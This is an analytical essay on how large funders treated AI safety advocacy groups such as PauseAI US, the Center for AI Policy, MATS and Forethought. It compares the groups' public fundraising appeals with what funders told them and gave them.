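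The Speculation Grants had secured PauseAI US a place in the round, so the panel could consider it, and its decision to recommend nothing was a refusal. The panel's reasons are unclear. Elmore expected feedback from SFF but had not received any when she answered questions in the thread.

Some readers suspected a conflict of interest. One pointed out that many major funders had personal investments in AI companies. Another added that Jaan Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, although he did not seem to choose SFF's grants himself. Elmore believed that he appoints others to choose because of his investments, and thought the people he appointed might favour the industry more than they realised. Someone else replied that his reasons for delegating were mostly unrelated to his investments.

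SFF's later grants count against the suspicion. In 2025 it recommended $1.6 million, mostly Tallinn's money, for MIRI, which also wants AI developers to stop. So his investments did not keep him from funding a campaign for a halt. SFF's 2024 panel may have doubted Elmore's group or protests as a method, or nobody on it may have been excited about either.

PauseAI US, which one rich man's fund had turned down, raised about $100,000 from its public appeal, two thirds of the target. Nearly all of this came from one wealthy supporter, Greg Colbourn, who gave a bitcoin worth $90,000 and wrote that he was disappointed in the big funders for concentrating on technical safety research.

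Longterm Wiki's reference page *PauseAI*, which relies on the group's tax filing, lists PauseAI US's 2024 revenue as $288,319. This is close to a year's planned spending, so the group was short of money for 2025 after a fairly normal year.

### "Political reasons" and tax status

Soon afterwards PauseAI US took part in the EA Forum's Donation Election, in which users vote on how to divide a pot of money among charities. Elmore asked people to choose her group over the Animal Welfare Fund, which she considered its main competitor, because a small group would gain more from the money. She added that "Open Phil will not fund us for political reasons" and "We have no big funders". PauseAI US ranked well but too low to win any of the pot, though some donors who had read the discussion gave to it separately.

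She did not explain what "political reasons" meant. It could mean that Open Philanthropy feared for its reputation, or that it disliked the policy she was asking for. In the same post she called PauseAI US a political organisation that many common charitable funders exclude, which suggests a third meaning, a rule about which kinds of group a foundation will fund. She also listed independence from Open Philanthropy and the AI companies among her group's strengths, so a refusal from Open Philanthropy supported her case for donating.

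For part of this period PauseAI US could not have got a foundation grant anyway, because it did not have the right legal form. Elmore started in 2023 as an individual organiser. Her early crowdfunding page, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, proposed letter-writing parties, calls to senators and demonstrations. She could leave her job because individual donors who did not need a tax deduction gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each. She also got an individual grant from Lightspeed, a small grant programme. She could approach foundations only after Manifund agreed to be her fiscal sponsor in return for 5% of the group's income.

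PauseAI US later got its own charitable status, which removed the barrier, and closed its Manifund page. American law still limited its lobbying, as a charity, to roughly 20% of its spending, and it had applied to set up a sister organisation without that limit. The earlier lack of charitable status may explain any missing grants from 2023 and early 2024, but it does not explain SFF's decision in late 2024.

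### What Elmore says happened in 2023

Elmore gave a fuller account at the end of 2025, in a bitter forum post explaining that she no longer considered herself an effective altruist. She wrote that in 2023 Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. She said staff had "just lied" to her and made her feel stupid so that she would drop it. She did not repeat the reasons or name who gave them. It is also unclear whether she had applied for a grant or only discussed the idea.

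Her explanation of the motive is an allegation. She wrote that she "now" knew Open Philanthropy had acted this way because doing so served Anthropic's interests, and added in a comment that Open Philanthropy wanted Anthropic to win. She did not say how she learned this. A year earlier she had blamed "political reasons", which is a different explanation unless she meant the politics of the AI industry.

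Elmore also appealed for $1 million so that she could build a reserve and hire more staff. She expected to spend $440,000 in 2026, about 50% more than the budget she had published in 2024. When a commenter inferred from her "fundraising challenges" that major funders were not excited about her group, she took offence. She replied that PauseAI US had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SFF, and that its finances were probably healthier than those of most charities that depend on Open Philanthropy. The commenter withdrew the remark and noted that a refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to a project narrowly missing the funder's threshold.

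Within about a year, Elmore went from saying that PauseAI US had no big funders to naming two. Both statements may have been fair at the time, because new grants could have arrived in between, but the 2024 statement left out SFF's Speculation Grants. A reader who saw only the first appeal would have thought that large funders had all declined to support PauseAI US.

### The charge of serving Anthropic

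A year before Elmore made this charge, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy answered a more general version of it. Some people doubted that his organisation's staff and grantees often criticised the leading AI companies, so in the thread under his November 2024 post he shared examples of such criticism that a colleague had collected. He called them a "convenience sample".

A commenter questioned some of the names, including two critics who wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Muehlhauser agreed that including them was a mistake, because Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, and offered a critical tweet by a grantee, Matt Reardon, in their place. The commenter also asked about Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, remembering that the centre had once avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser kept Neyman on the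 list because Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and was willing to do so again.

The corrected list shows that people could criticise AI companies while working for Open Philanthropy or taking its grants, which would be odd if Open Philanthropy's purpose were to protect Anthropic. It doesn't show how common such criticism was. It also doesn't address Elmore's specific complaint, because a funder can tolerate critics and still refuse to fund a campaign to stop the companies' work. A grant from Open Philanthropy to a group demanding a halt would be much better evidence against her complaint. Its grants to MIRI don't count, because the last was in 2020, before MIRI began its campaign for a halt.

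Open Philanthropy had ties to people at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who now runs the company, was one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. That connection makes the question reasonable, but it isn't evidence of why staff turned Elmore away seven years later.

Muehlhauser's views suggest a more ordinary explanation. He wrote, speaking only for himself, that people who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone should argue this loudly, and that a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and that public argument was a small part of what was needed. A grantmaker with these views could easily rate a protest group below a think tank. Open Philanthropy would then have refused on merit, though Elmore would still have good reason to disagree.

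### PauseAI's income

At least one large funder has supported both organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), published in May, lists a recommended grant of $200,000 to Elmore's group for raising public awareness and involving communities. The grant is a little under half of the group's projected budget for the year.

FLI was reportedly also the largest donor to PauseAI, giving about €423,000 in 2025. Longterm Wiki puts PauseAI's total from donors up to December 2025 at €715,000. If both figures are right, FLI supplied nearly three fifths of that total. PauseAI's leaders seem to have been uneasy about this dependence, as they said in their 2026 appeal that they wanted to hire a fundraising director so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing".

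The appeal warned that the money would run out in October 2026. It set out what PauseAI would do at three levels of income:

| Yearly income | What PauseAI would do with it |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | keep its executive team and hold two training conferences |
| about $1 million | hire five more people, start groups in Asia and give new national groups seed money |
| about $3.5 million | run paid campaigns, employ senior lobbyists in places such as the UK and EU, and support national groups at roughly ten times the level |

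PauseAI also ran smaller appeals, such as one in December 2025 for €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month.

Da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI had done everything since 2023 on less than $600,000, which is hard to reconcile with the total from donors of more than $800,000. The difference should have left more than $200,000 in mid-2026, enough to survive at least eight months at the lowest level in the table, but they reported having only enough money for four. PauseAI may have been spending faster after it hired its new executive team, or it may have promised some of the money to national groups. A donor could find out by asking for the accounts.

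PauseAI's leaders complained that the wider AI safety field undervalued social movements, but the appeal did not say that any large funder had refused the group. The replies contain several reasons why a funder might honestly place a low value on such movements. One reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated because PauseAI doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies are building the most advanced AI. This reader guessed that a treaty was about three times as likely to come from American policymakers as from Australian ones. A volunteer in Australia answered that other countries could still press the two powers to negotiate, but agreed that approaching American policymakers directly was best.

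Another sympathetic reader pointed out that the US government had recently banned Anthropic's Fable model without any visible public pressure, which seemed to contradict the claim that politicians need a constituency before they act. Fournes conceded that this claim would be too strong. He argued that a lasting international pause would conflict with powerful interests in a way that a single order did not, and that one official could undo such an order as easily as another had made it. The same reader noted that FLI's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and wondered whether PauseAI had a poor reputation. Fournes attributed the difference to PauseAI's smaller reach, since FLI had spent $17 million in 2024.

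PauseAI may also overstate its successes. It said that people at the assembly after the London march had come round to the idea of a pause "of their own accord". An attendee replied that nobody seemed to have changed their mind, and that the organising groups had already agreed before the march to demand a pause.

### PauseAI UK's three months

PauseAI paid all of PauseAI UK's costs until the middle of 2026. PauseAI was then becoming a federation in which each national group raises its own money, so PauseAI UK, which costs about £100,000 a year to run, had to find other donors. In its appeal on Manifund, PauseAI UK wrote that it had about three months of money left at its lowest rate of spending, and had raised around £13,000 from individuals in two months. Donations at that pace would cover a little over three quarters of its usual costs.

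The group has done a lot for its size. More than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. A couple of months later, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the group's only evidence is the order of events.

The appeal gives no sign that a large funder refused the British group. As a division of PauseAI, the group had not sought independent donations before, so large funders had hardly had a chance to decline it. Its three months of runway resulted from a change inside PauseAI, and the appeal provides very little evidence of what large funders think of protests in Britain.

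### Support for campaigners in 2026

SFF may have stopped funding this kind of work. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026) wrote that SFF had blocked all funding for advocacy and for anything resembling "calls for violence", defined so broadly that it covered jokes by fictional characters. According to the commenter, SFF had basically told PauseAI that it could not get money for that reason.

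If this is true, SFF has stopped funding campaigning groups in general rather than judged PauseAI in particular. That would reverse its 2025 policy, when it recommended large sums for MIRI and Encode. But the claim comes from only one person. SFF was due to publish its 2026 recommendations during the autumn, and a full list with no campaigning groups would be much better evidence.

The concern about violence arose from an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Goldman (2026) reported in April, in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that PauseAI and Stop AI both faced questions afterward. Stop AI is a separate group that uses more disruptive methods, and Elmore says she expelled its founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. The similar names still cause trouble for PauseAI. One forum user blamed PauseAI for interrupting a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then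 found out that the protesters came from Stop AI. A funder worried about publicity has to consider such mistakes even if PauseAI does nothing wrong.

Around the start of September, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US, objecting to attacks on people's character. Elmore had publicly condemned people who work at AI companies or are friendly with those who do, and had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of the companies' employees. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic" to cut ties and would probably change the organisation's name. Others defended Elmore, arguing that harsh criticism makes it easier for everyone else to speak plainly.

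Elmore's manner puts off some potential donors and attracts others. Dave Kasten, who said she had compared him to a supporter of slavery, wrote that he would never donate to PauseAI US while she was associated with it. Another reader found much of her writing appealing and was considering a donation, partly because Anthropic's staff were unlikely to fund her. One commenter expected the quarrel to end the group by scaring away its remaining funders. Large funders who decline PauseAI US now may be reacting to Elmore's conduct. But most of the public complaints date from 2025 and 2026, so they do little to explain what Open Philanthropy told her in 2023.

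Larger sums go to other kinds of advocacy. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview listed American policy advocacy among the underfunded areas that its AI team had supported in 2025, without mentioning protests or local groups. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that its gifts to Public First Action, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI and works with politicians of both parties, had reached $40 million. That is more than 65 times what PauseAI says it has spent in total.

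New grassroots groups are also competing for the same donors. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American election and eventually to secure a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It posted its announcement on the EA Forum partly to find donors there.

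## Lobbying Congress: the Center for AI Policy

PauseAI US can do only a limited amount of lobbying because it is a charity. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) chose a different legal form so that it could lobby Congress full-time for strong AI safety laws. It opened in June 2023 and ran out of money two years later. Its director and one of its employees each wrote about why it closed, and they disagree about how much CAIP was to blame.

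### What CAIP wanted from Congress

CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a kind of American nonprofit that may campaign for particular laws and endorse candidates. Donors cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) from their taxes, and many foundations cannot give to one.

CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, was a lawyer who had worked on product safety cases. He wrote and edited its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which would require private auditors to examine the most advanced AI systems. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales. People who together suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue, and the government could act at once against a system that was escaping human control.

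CAIP did not ask for a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe wrote that congressional staff responded to that idea with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting, while discussing audits got him invited back. He argued that the bill would still help a government that later wanted a pause, because officials would already know who owned the chips and would have experts on hand.

Four volunteers with no political experience started CAIP, and much of that team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires in late 2023. It reached its full size of ten in January 2025. By then it needed at least $1.6 million a year, more than 90% of it for pay and health insurance. SFF, which backed CAIP more than once, is the only large funder that either account names as a past supporter. Several other donors made six-figure donations in 2024 after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe's later posts imply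 that CAIP cost its donors about $2 million in total.

### The appeal of May 2025

In May 2025 Green-Lowe told EA Forum readers that CAIP would close within 30 days unless they gave money. It had about $150,000 left, a little more than one month's costs. He wrote that he could not sensibly make cuts because CAIP already had only two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

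He said the shortfall had surprised him. In 2024 it took him about 80 hours to find a new employee and one hour to raise the money for that person's annual salary. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half, because its reputation among AI safety funders had "quietly plummeted". He named eight parties that had turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF, Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang.

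The list is less damning than it looks. MIRI had its own campaign to pay for, Alexander and Zhang are individuals, and Manifund is a crowdfunding site where CAIP had just opened a page, which Green-Lowe also counted among his remaining hopes. That leaves four large funders. One, the LTFF, had rejected CAIP in March 2024, when by Green-Lowe's account money was still easy to raise. He tried again a year later, but his email went to a spam folder. The LTFF's refusal therefore can't show what changed in 2025.

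CAIP also had a cash-flow problem. Green-Lowe was still waiting for decisions from FLI and SFF, the two large funders most open to advocacy. FLI would not announce its grants until June, and SFF, which had also announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups, was unlikely to pay before September. Even if every remaining source had given near the high end of what he hoped for, CAIP would barely have covered its 2025 costs.

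As proof of CAIP's value, Green-Lowe offered a long list of what it had produced in under two years, including:

- 406 meetings with congressional offices, or about four a week
- 20 events
- 46 appearances in mainstream media
- 14 research papers and 13 filings to government agencies.

These figures show that CAIP's staff were busy, but there is less evidence that they changed what anyone in Congress did. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but Green-Lowe could not name the offices without breaking Washington's conventions, and none of the bills passed. CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories to check who was ordering synthetic DNA. A congressman CAIP had endorsed later sent AI companies a letter that echoed some language from CAIP's candidate survey.

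Green-Lowe argued that CAIP's work would prepare congressional staff for the moment Congress was ready to act, which he expected only after a disaster or the growth of a mass movement. He wanted staff to have a familiar plan and trusted advisers by then. He thought the AI safety movement had wasted such an opening in spring 2023 because it had neither. If he was right, a funder could not have measured most of CAIP's value in 2025.

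### What readers suspected

One reader complained that CAIP's achievements were hard to verify. He had found only two of its staff posting on the EA Forum, and thought it would be strange if a new account could ask for $1.6 million and get it. Green-Lowe replied that he had pitched CAIP to the reader at a conference in October 2023 and later sent him a 15-page estimate of its impact. He added that CAIP also published a weekly newsletter and an annual report, and that he would gladly have taken any doubtful donor to a meeting. He admitted that CAIP, which had relied on large donors and turned to the public only as a last resort, should perhaps have posted on the forums earlier.

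The reader then softened his criticism and said he disliked funders' secrecy. Green-Lowe's reply shows that CAIP was open about its activities, but a donor who sat in on a meeting would still have had to guess what difference the meeting made.

Another commenter, who worked in government relations and had met Green-Lowe, said that articles in Politico and elsewhere tying AI safety groups to their rich backers had made it riskier for prominent donors to support work on federal policy. The commenter did not know whether this had influenced any of CAIP's funders. Green-Lowe had claimed in the appeal that coverage had since improved, partly through CAIP's own work with journalists. If so, the risk to donors should have been falling when they withdrew.

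Like readers of PauseAI US's thread, someone else suspected that funders with stakes in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. This person was not confident, and pointed out that Tallinn had supported CAIP.

One commenter raised the most useful objection, adverse selection. When every well-informed funder has passed on a group, the group is probably worse than it looks to an outsider. He added that funders have strong reasons not to criticise a group in public, and that "heard from third parties" can be a good reason to refuse if the third parties know the field. He contrasted CAIP with Lightcone, which an Open Philanthropy grantmaker had publicly praised after the funding stopped. He invited any funder to tell him he was being paranoid about CAIP, and none appears to have done so.

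Not every donor reasons this way. In the forum post *Where I am donating in 2024*, an individual donor put an 80% probability on Open Philanthropy having bad judgement about AI policy and preferred not to fund anything it had funded. A reader called that position bizarre. One person who had looked at CAIP in 2024 gave it $10,000 after the appeal, guessing that institutions were too timid about political work. He also worried that the money would be wasted if CAIP closed anyway, and CAIP had ceased operations by June.

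### Research versus advocacy

The appeal was the first post in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-part series in which Green-Lowe argued that CAIP's trouble was part of a wider pattern. He thought funders spent far too much on researching AI policies and far too little on persuading politicians to adopt them.

He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He took job titles from websites and LinkedIn profiles, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out technical researchers, government employees and CAIP's own ten staff, who he expected would soon need other jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. When he assumed that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of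 a professional advocate, the ratio was still almost three to one. He kept the list of names private, so few people can check the count.

Green-Lowe used an analogy with building to argue that this ratio is backwards. One surveyor greatly benefits a site with 1,000 workers by making all of them more productive, but two friends building houses by themselves would be foolish to have one survey full-time. In his view policy researchers are like the surveyors, since their work reduces risk only by making advocates more effective, and there are too few advocates for it to matter much. He listed eleven policy ideas that researchers had already proposed but that nobody had drafted as law or taken to Congress.

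The analogy holds only if builders already know what to build, and Open Philanthropy disagreed on this point. Luke Muehlhauser, in his November 2024 statement as lukeprog, listed open questions about which risks mattered most, how soon the worst could happen and what would reduce them. For that reason, he wrote, most of his team's money in AI policy had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, not to advocating specific measures. His statement confirms Green-Lowe's description of Open Philanthropy's preference. Whether the preference was a mistake depends on how confident one is that a law like CAIP's would help. Congress very rarely repeals its own laws, so a bad one could last for decades. Green-Lowe used the rarity of repeal as a reason to lobby Congress and not the president.

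The LTFF had faced the same complaint earlier. Around 2022, a forum user found only one policy grant in the fund's published reports, from 2019, and learned of at least one more that the fund had not written up. The user also knew of several policy groups that seemed competent but that the fund had rejected, one of which then got money from FTX. An LTFF manager has since written that the fund was trying to make more policy grants, but that its ties to effective altruism made some of them difficult to publicise. Public records therefore probably understate what funders spend on policy work, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

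Green-Lowe explained the preference by saying that grantmakers fund people like themselves. He looked up the careers of staff at five large funders and counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 political experts, nearly four to one. This ratio is similar to the one for the whole field, which is suggestive but proves little about the cause, since a funder with good reasons to prefer research would also hire researchers. His count of political experts is also uncertain, because only one person clearly qualified. He reached five by counting five doubtful cases as half an expert each and ten people with minor experience as 15% of an expert each.

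He did find a gap that funders seemed to recognise. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after making its final decision on CAIP, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist in June.

### What the funders told CAIP

In the appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that none of the parties that had refused CAIP "had any specific critiques of our work that they were able to share". But Open Philanthropy's final email to him, which he reproduces in his last post, contains some. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy but questioned its "political aptitudes". It described CAIP's lobbying record as better than staff had first thought but still not strong enough, and suggested that CAIP was best at things an ordinary charity could do, such as developing policy ideas. Because Open Philanthropy decided before April 2025, Green-Lowe almost certainly received the email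 before he wrote the appeal.

He could fairly call these criticisms vague, since the email gives no examples and no measure of a good lobbying record. But a reader of the appeal would have wanted to know that the largest funder in the field doubted CAIP's skill at politics, which was the main thing CAIP was asking people to pay for.

The email also gives a reason unrelated to CAIP's quality. Open Philanthropy set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups because their sensitivity and poor tax treatment made donors scarce. It wrote that several groups were now doing good work in the area and that there was too little money to fund them all. Open Philanthropy refused CAIP on merit, but it held CAIP to a higher standard than it would have held a research group.

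The other funders told him less:

| Funder | What it told CAIP |
|---|---|
| Longview | CAIP was doing good work, but there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund |
| LTFF | a standard rejection in 2024; in later conversations, one manager thought political advocacy in general unpromising and another feared that CAIP was blurring its message about extinction |
| SFF | anonymous comments, including one from a recommender who could not fund CAIP because better American policy groups had applied |
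| Macroscopic Ventures | its advisers had discussed CAIP and it would not make a grant |

The LTFF manager who doubted political advocacy had also worked at CAIP, and told Green-Lowe it didn't seem to be producing the results he was looking for. Another recommender at SFF admitted "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Green-Lowe heard privately that many of the people funders consulted in Washington were fairly junior. If several funders asked the same small circle, their refusals reflect fewer independent judgements than the appeal's list suggests, and one unfavourable opinion could have contributed to several of them.

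No funder seems to have publicly explained its decision. The emails are available only because Green-Lowe published them. He sent the five largest funders a draft a week before publishing, and several offered corrections, so his account of what they told him is probably accurate.

Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish scoring systems. He had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where a programme could earn, for example, up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. One AI safety grantmaker objected that lobbyists would hold pointless meetings to meet the targets. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule a score if they explained why. He added that food inspectors use checklists and restaurants still end up cleaner.

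His suggestion suits housing better than lobbying, because a funder can count apartments but would find it difficult to score three anonymous edits to bills that died under any system. The former CAIP employee at the LTFF once proposed comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later told Green-Lowe that such estimates were too difficult to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgement.

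### The post-mortem of September 2025

Tristan Williams, a former CAIP research fellow, published his own account that September. He agreed with Green-Lowe that funders undervalued advocacy, but he listed CAIP's own failings first. While he was writing, several people who knew the funders told him that these failings mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy, which partly changed his mind.

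In his view, CAIP's worst mistake was probably hiring too quickly. Some employees did not suit their roles, and the team lacked technical expertise. A restructuring helped, but some people were still in the wrong jobs. Without a clear direction, staff developed different ideas of what CAIP should do, and two founding members left early.

Green-Lowe had described the same hiring in his appeal as a sign of health. He wrote that he had been hiring suitable people as fast as he could find them and that money had not been the obstacle.

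| Possible reason | Green-Lowe | Williams | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring mistakes | not in the appeal, which mentions only turnover and the poor candidates that low salaries attracted | probably the most significant mistake | Open Philanthropy's "imperfect match" between CAIP's strengths and its activities |
| Founders leaving | the appeal says volunteers "moved on to other projects"; he gave more detail when commenters asked | a result of disagreement about direction | none from funders |
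| A high bar for advocacy | in his last post, from Open Philanthropy's email | a main reason | the same email |
| A preference for research | his main theory | one of several biases in funding | Muehlhauser's statement |
| Legal form | the appeal mentions only SFF's limits on 501(c)(4) groups | an obstacle with many donors | Open Philanthropy's email |
| Fear of making AI a partisan issue | not in the appeal | a reasonable concern that funders take too far | none specific to CAIP |

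The appeal's most serious omission, apart from Open Philanthropy's criticisms, was the departure of Green-Lowe's co-founder. Under questioning, Green-Lowe explained that the co-founder had left in spring 2024 after finding political change harder than expected and CAIP too weak to succeed in the time available. Green-Lowe agreed that CAIP would most likely fail at its mission, but thought the stakes justified trying. He also came to believe that funders had relied far too heavily on one person's loss of interest. The timing fits this account only loosely, because he said CAIP was still raising money easily in 2024, though funders may have taken months to hear the news or act on it.

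Williams is somewhat easier to believe on these points. CAIP had already closed, so he had less to gain, and he was criticising an organisation he had worked for and still admired. He also conceded that nobody really knew whether CAIP's work had made a difference. But he was still asking people to donate to advocacy and hoped someone would start a "CAIP 2.0", so his account of funders' biases should be read with the same caution as Green-Lowe's.

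Williams took two of the funders' concerns seriously. Some feared that a weak lobbying group would use up the limited time congressional staff give to AI safety. Williams thought a good event was more likely to increase staff members' interest, and pointed out that Representative Bill Foster had attended other AI safety events after visiting CAIP's demonstration day. Funders also worried that clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a party issue or produce a bad law. He accepted that this justified a higher bar for funding lobbying groups than for funding research, but thought funders had set it too high.

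### Money for other lobbyists

Williams estimated that direct advocacy received 2–3% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million a year, assuming total spending of about $800 million. Because many grants are unpublished, his 90% confidence interval for the share was 1% to 15%. The large funders with known figures gave somewhat over $500 million in 2025, and the same share of that would be about $13 million.

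A fair amount of this money went to groups doing similar work to CAIP. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a forum post inspired by Williams's, repeats his report that Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation for both its lobbying and its charitable work. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc* records that another lobbying group received $1.6 million, the same amount as CAIP's yearly budget, from SFF's 2024 round. FLI and SFF both supported Encode. Large funders did pay for lobbying, but they chose other groups, as Open Philanthropy and Longview had told CAIP.

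The groups that funders chose asked for somewhat different things than CAIP did. Americans for Responsible Innovation covers present harms as well as catastrophic ones, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund concentrated on the security of AI chips. Green-Lowe saw CAIP as one of very few groups openly demanding mandatory safety rules for American developers. After it closed, Williams knew of no advocacy group still drafting laws that strong. Funders may have judged CAIP's staff weak or its demands unrealistic, and their grants to other groups fit either explanation.

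More political money became available in 2026, including Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action. But *If you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a later forum post, still describes an enormous gap between funding for research and for advocacy, and blames the small number of institutions that control most of the money. The discussion of the same argument in *Stop donating to AI safety research* includes a useful correction. Ordinary charities such as MIRI and PauseAI US also do advocacy, so a shortage of money for 501(c)(4) groups is not the same as a shortage for advocacy. The post's author accepted this, but thought small donors could still use the legal form to identify groups that would struggle to get institutional money.

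The strongest argument for giving to a group like CAIP is that tax rules cut it off from some donations, whatever anyone thinks of its work. Williams calculated that these rules shut 501(c)(4) groups out of about 38% of American giving. A commenter on a Transformer article about campaign donations made the related point that donors to political 501(c)(4) groups get no tax benefit. Small donors who would not have claimed a deduction anyway lose no tax benefit by choosing such a group. They still have to decide whether it is good at lobbying. Open Philanthropy doubted that CAIP was, and the appeal did not mention this.

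## Groups that appealed to the public while large funders backed them

CAIP appealed to the public after the large funders had declined to fund it. Other groups asked the same readers for money while a large funder was paying for most of their work or recommending them to other donors. A donor therefore cannot conclude from an appeal alone that anyone refused to fund the group.

### MATS

In November 2025 the EA Forum held a Marginal Funding Week for charities to explain what they would do with more money. Howard and Tremlett (2025), in *What would your organisation do with extra funding?*, invited organisations to write a full post or a short answer. A charity had to do one of these to enter that year's Donation Election, so even one with no shortage of money had a reason to take part. The two organisations that answered in the thread were New Incentives, which pays families in northern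 Nigeria small sums to have their children vaccinated, and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

Ryan Kidd, who answered for MATS, wrote that it was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but had "big scaling plans". MATS was supporting 100 fellows twice a year. It wanted to take 120 in each of its summer and winter 2026 programmes, add an autumn programme, and start a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers. Each additional fellow would cost $40,800. Kidd gave no total, but the 40 extra places in summer and winter would cost about $1.6 million, and an autumn programme for 100 fellows about $4.1 million more.

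MATS's accounts support his description. The cash gifts listed in its *Financial Transparency* total $20.9 million for 2025, of which $20.0 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. The last of those payments, $3.6 million, arrived in September, two months before Kidd's answer. SFF gave $289,000. Gifts that appear to be from individuals total $72,400, slightly less than the cost of two fellows.

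Kidd mentioned only growth, though he could have argued that MATS needed more independence. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had supplied about 65% of MATS's $6.2 million in cash gifts the year before, so MATS was becoming much more dependent on one source.

Coefficient Giving may have declined to pay for part of the expansion. Kidd's description would fit a group whose main funder covers its present size but not its plans. Even then, Coefficient Giving would have refused to fund extra places, not the kind of work MATS does. The appeal is not evidence that large funders neglect the training of safety researchers.

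### Forethought

Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. One of its main subjects is how a small group might use AI to seize power. In late 2025 it had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 and asked for enough to reach June 2027. According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser*, that required $2.4 million on its basic budget or $3.9 million on a larger one.

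| | Basic budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2026 | $4.1 million | $5.1 million |
| Staff (full-time equivalent) | about 13 | about 16 |
| Amount sought, to June 2027 | $2.4 million | $3.9 million |

The larger budget is $1 million a year higher, which accounts for the $1.5 million difference between the two targets over the 18 months to June 2027. Forethought was hiring and had been impressed by the applicants. It expected to take on at least three researchers, but thought that without more money it might hire fewer than it should. It also wanted to run fellowships and events, and to start work on subjects such as digital rights and space governance.

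Forethought wrote that Longview and Coefficient Giving had evaluated and endorsed it and were recommending it to donors they knew. An endorsement is weaker support than the grant funding MATS had. Forethought did not say whether either funder had given it money, or why they were recommending it to other donors.

A policy that Good Ventures adopted in 2024 may explain Forethought's public appeal. Digital rights and space governance resemble the "post-alignment" causes on Todd's list, so Coefficient Giving's staff may have liked Forethought's work and looked for donors who were freer to fund it. But Good Ventures had reopened digital minds and macrostrategy by the time of the appeal, and Forethought did not complain of any restriction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel was also interested, and the fund listed Forethought among the further funding opportunities from its 2025 round.

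### Palisade Research and a donor's list

Palisade Research builds demonstrations of what AI systems can do when people use them to hack or deceive, and shows them to policymakers. It was one of 28 groups that Michael Dickens, an individual donor, reviewed in *Where I am donating in 2024*, which he posted on 19 November of that year. He spent an hour or two on each and ranked his five favourites:

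1. AI Safety and Governance Fund, a very small project to test which messages about AI risk persuade people
2. PauseAI US
3. CAIP
4. Palisade Research
5. MIRI

He planned to give $40,000 in all, $30,000 of it to PauseAI US.

Dickens preferred not to donate to anything Open Philanthropy had funded. He believed it chose groups that behaved respectably and played down the risk of extinction, and avoided groups working against AI companies, so he took its money as a sign that a group had picked a strategy he didn't expect to work. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that one can disagree with a funder without treating its approval as a mark against a group. He would have been more sympathetic to the argument that Open Philanthropy's money makes a kind of work less neglected. Dickens replied that he considered the money only "weak to moderate evidence" and that it had hardly affected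 his ranking, because he had looked at what the groups did.

On 21 November Alex Lawsen wrote in the same thread that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to Palisade. He had investigated the grant himself and was happy that Dickens also liked Palisade's work. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support* (2024) lists the grant as $1,680,000, awarded in June 2024, five months before Dickens published his list.

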